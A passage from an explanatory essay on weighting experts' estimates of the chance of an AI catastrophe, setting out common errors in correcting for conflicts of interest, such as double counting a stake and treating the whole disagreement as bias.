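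The choice of whom to ask, and how much to trust a good forecasting record relative to knowledge of the subject, can change the result more than any of the adjustments for stakes. The last row adds forecasters whose estimate is a tenth of the academics', in line with the gap in the tournament, and the result falls to 3.4%. A reader who reports "8.6%" should therefore say which groups he included and give a range.

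The range of estimates matters for some decisions and not others. A government that would act on any risk above 1% would act on every estimate in the table, so it doesn't need to settle who is biased. It would need to settle that if it would act only on a risk above 8%.

### Common errors

The most common error is probably to look for stakes only among one's opponents. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* charts public figures' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Its conflict-of-interest label covers people who lead or co-founded frontier AI companies. That definition leaves out a campaigner whose income depends on donors' fear of AI and a professor known for dismissing the danger. The chart accompanies a book on human extinction from AI, and the book's authors presumably have a stake in readers finding the subject important.

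O'Donovan and colleagues are also more alert to other people's stakes than to their own. They recommend scepticism towards anyone with a political or financial stake in a technology, and point out that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the AI Impacts survey. Their own team belongs to a centre for responsible innovation, and they conclude that policymakers and researchers should work on risks of clear public concern and talk more with the public. This stake is a reason to check how they sorted the answers, just as one would check AI Impacts' questions, but not a reason to reject their data.

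A reader can check for this error by seeing whether his list of biased experts includes anyone he agrees with.

Counting one stake twice is easier to miss, because each step looks reasonable. Suppose the reader lowers the safety staff's 30% to 21% because of their jobs, and then decides that 21% still sounds too high for people with such jobs and lowers it again. The same fact now appears in two lines of his working. (Halving their weight as well isn't double counting if the lower weight covers only his uncertainty about the size of the bias.)

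Setting the correction for bias equal to the whole disagreement is a disguised way of ignoring the safety staff. Someone who sees that safety staff are 2.1 units above academics might call the entire gap bias and subtract it, which lowers the safety staff's estimate to exactly 5% and the pooled estimate to 6.0%. This removes the effect of their pay, but it also removes the effects of their prior beliefs, their reading and any evidence they have. The corrected estimate will match the academics' estimate whatever the safety staff say.

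Someone who assumes the direction of a bias will often explain opposite statements by the same company as self-interested. If the company's head warns of extinction, they call the warning marketing, and if he says his models are safe, they say he is protecting sales. As with Altman's changing statements, these explanations mean little unless the person chose a direction beforehand. Someone who can't choose a direction can still give the estimate less weight. In the example, halving the company staff's weight again lowers the pooled estimate only from 8.6% to 8.5%, because their 10% was already close to the average.

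The last error is to treat a reason to give an estimate less weight as proof that the estimate is wrong. Even if effective altruists paid for the 5% survey, that wouldn't show that the risk is negligible. In the pooled example, a reader who throws out every interested expert ends at 5%, the academics' figure, not at zero. To justify a lower figure, the reader would need an argument that the risk is low.
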